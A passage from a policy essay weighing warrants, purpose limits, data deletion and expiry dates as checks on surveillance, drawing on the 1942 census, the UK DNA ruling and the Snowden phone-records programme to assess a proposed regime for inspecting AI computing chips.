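Most proposals to limit these harms include warrants, a narrow purpose, deletion of data and an expiry date. Warrants at least force officials to write down what they are looking for and why. But American judges refuse very few wiretap applications, perhaps because police don't submit weak ones, or because judges trust the police too readily. Courts can also admit evidence from an invalid warrant. The first judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant "plainly" violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith.

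Legislators can repeal a rule that limits data to one purpose. Americans answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality, but in 1942 Congress lifted the protection for the duration of the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. It is safer for the government not to have the data. Since 1986 Congress has prohibited the federal government from creating a national registry of gun owners, and it could exclude consumer graphics cards from a chip registry in the same way.

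A court can make a government delete the data it holds on innocent people. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain couldn't keep the DNA profiles of people who hadn't been convicted. The government took about five years to remove more than 1.7 million profiles of innocent adults and children.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, although Congress has often renewed surveillance laws with little change. In 2013 Snowden revealed an American programme that collected records of nearly everyone's phone calls. An official oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and it ended in 2015, when the law behind it came up for renewal. An expiry date on computer monitoring would therefore be most useful if inspectors had to publish how many clusters they had found and how many innocent people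 they had investigated. But a company or government that expected the inspections to end could keep its chips hidden and wait, a drawback that an expiry date didn't have for phone surveillance.
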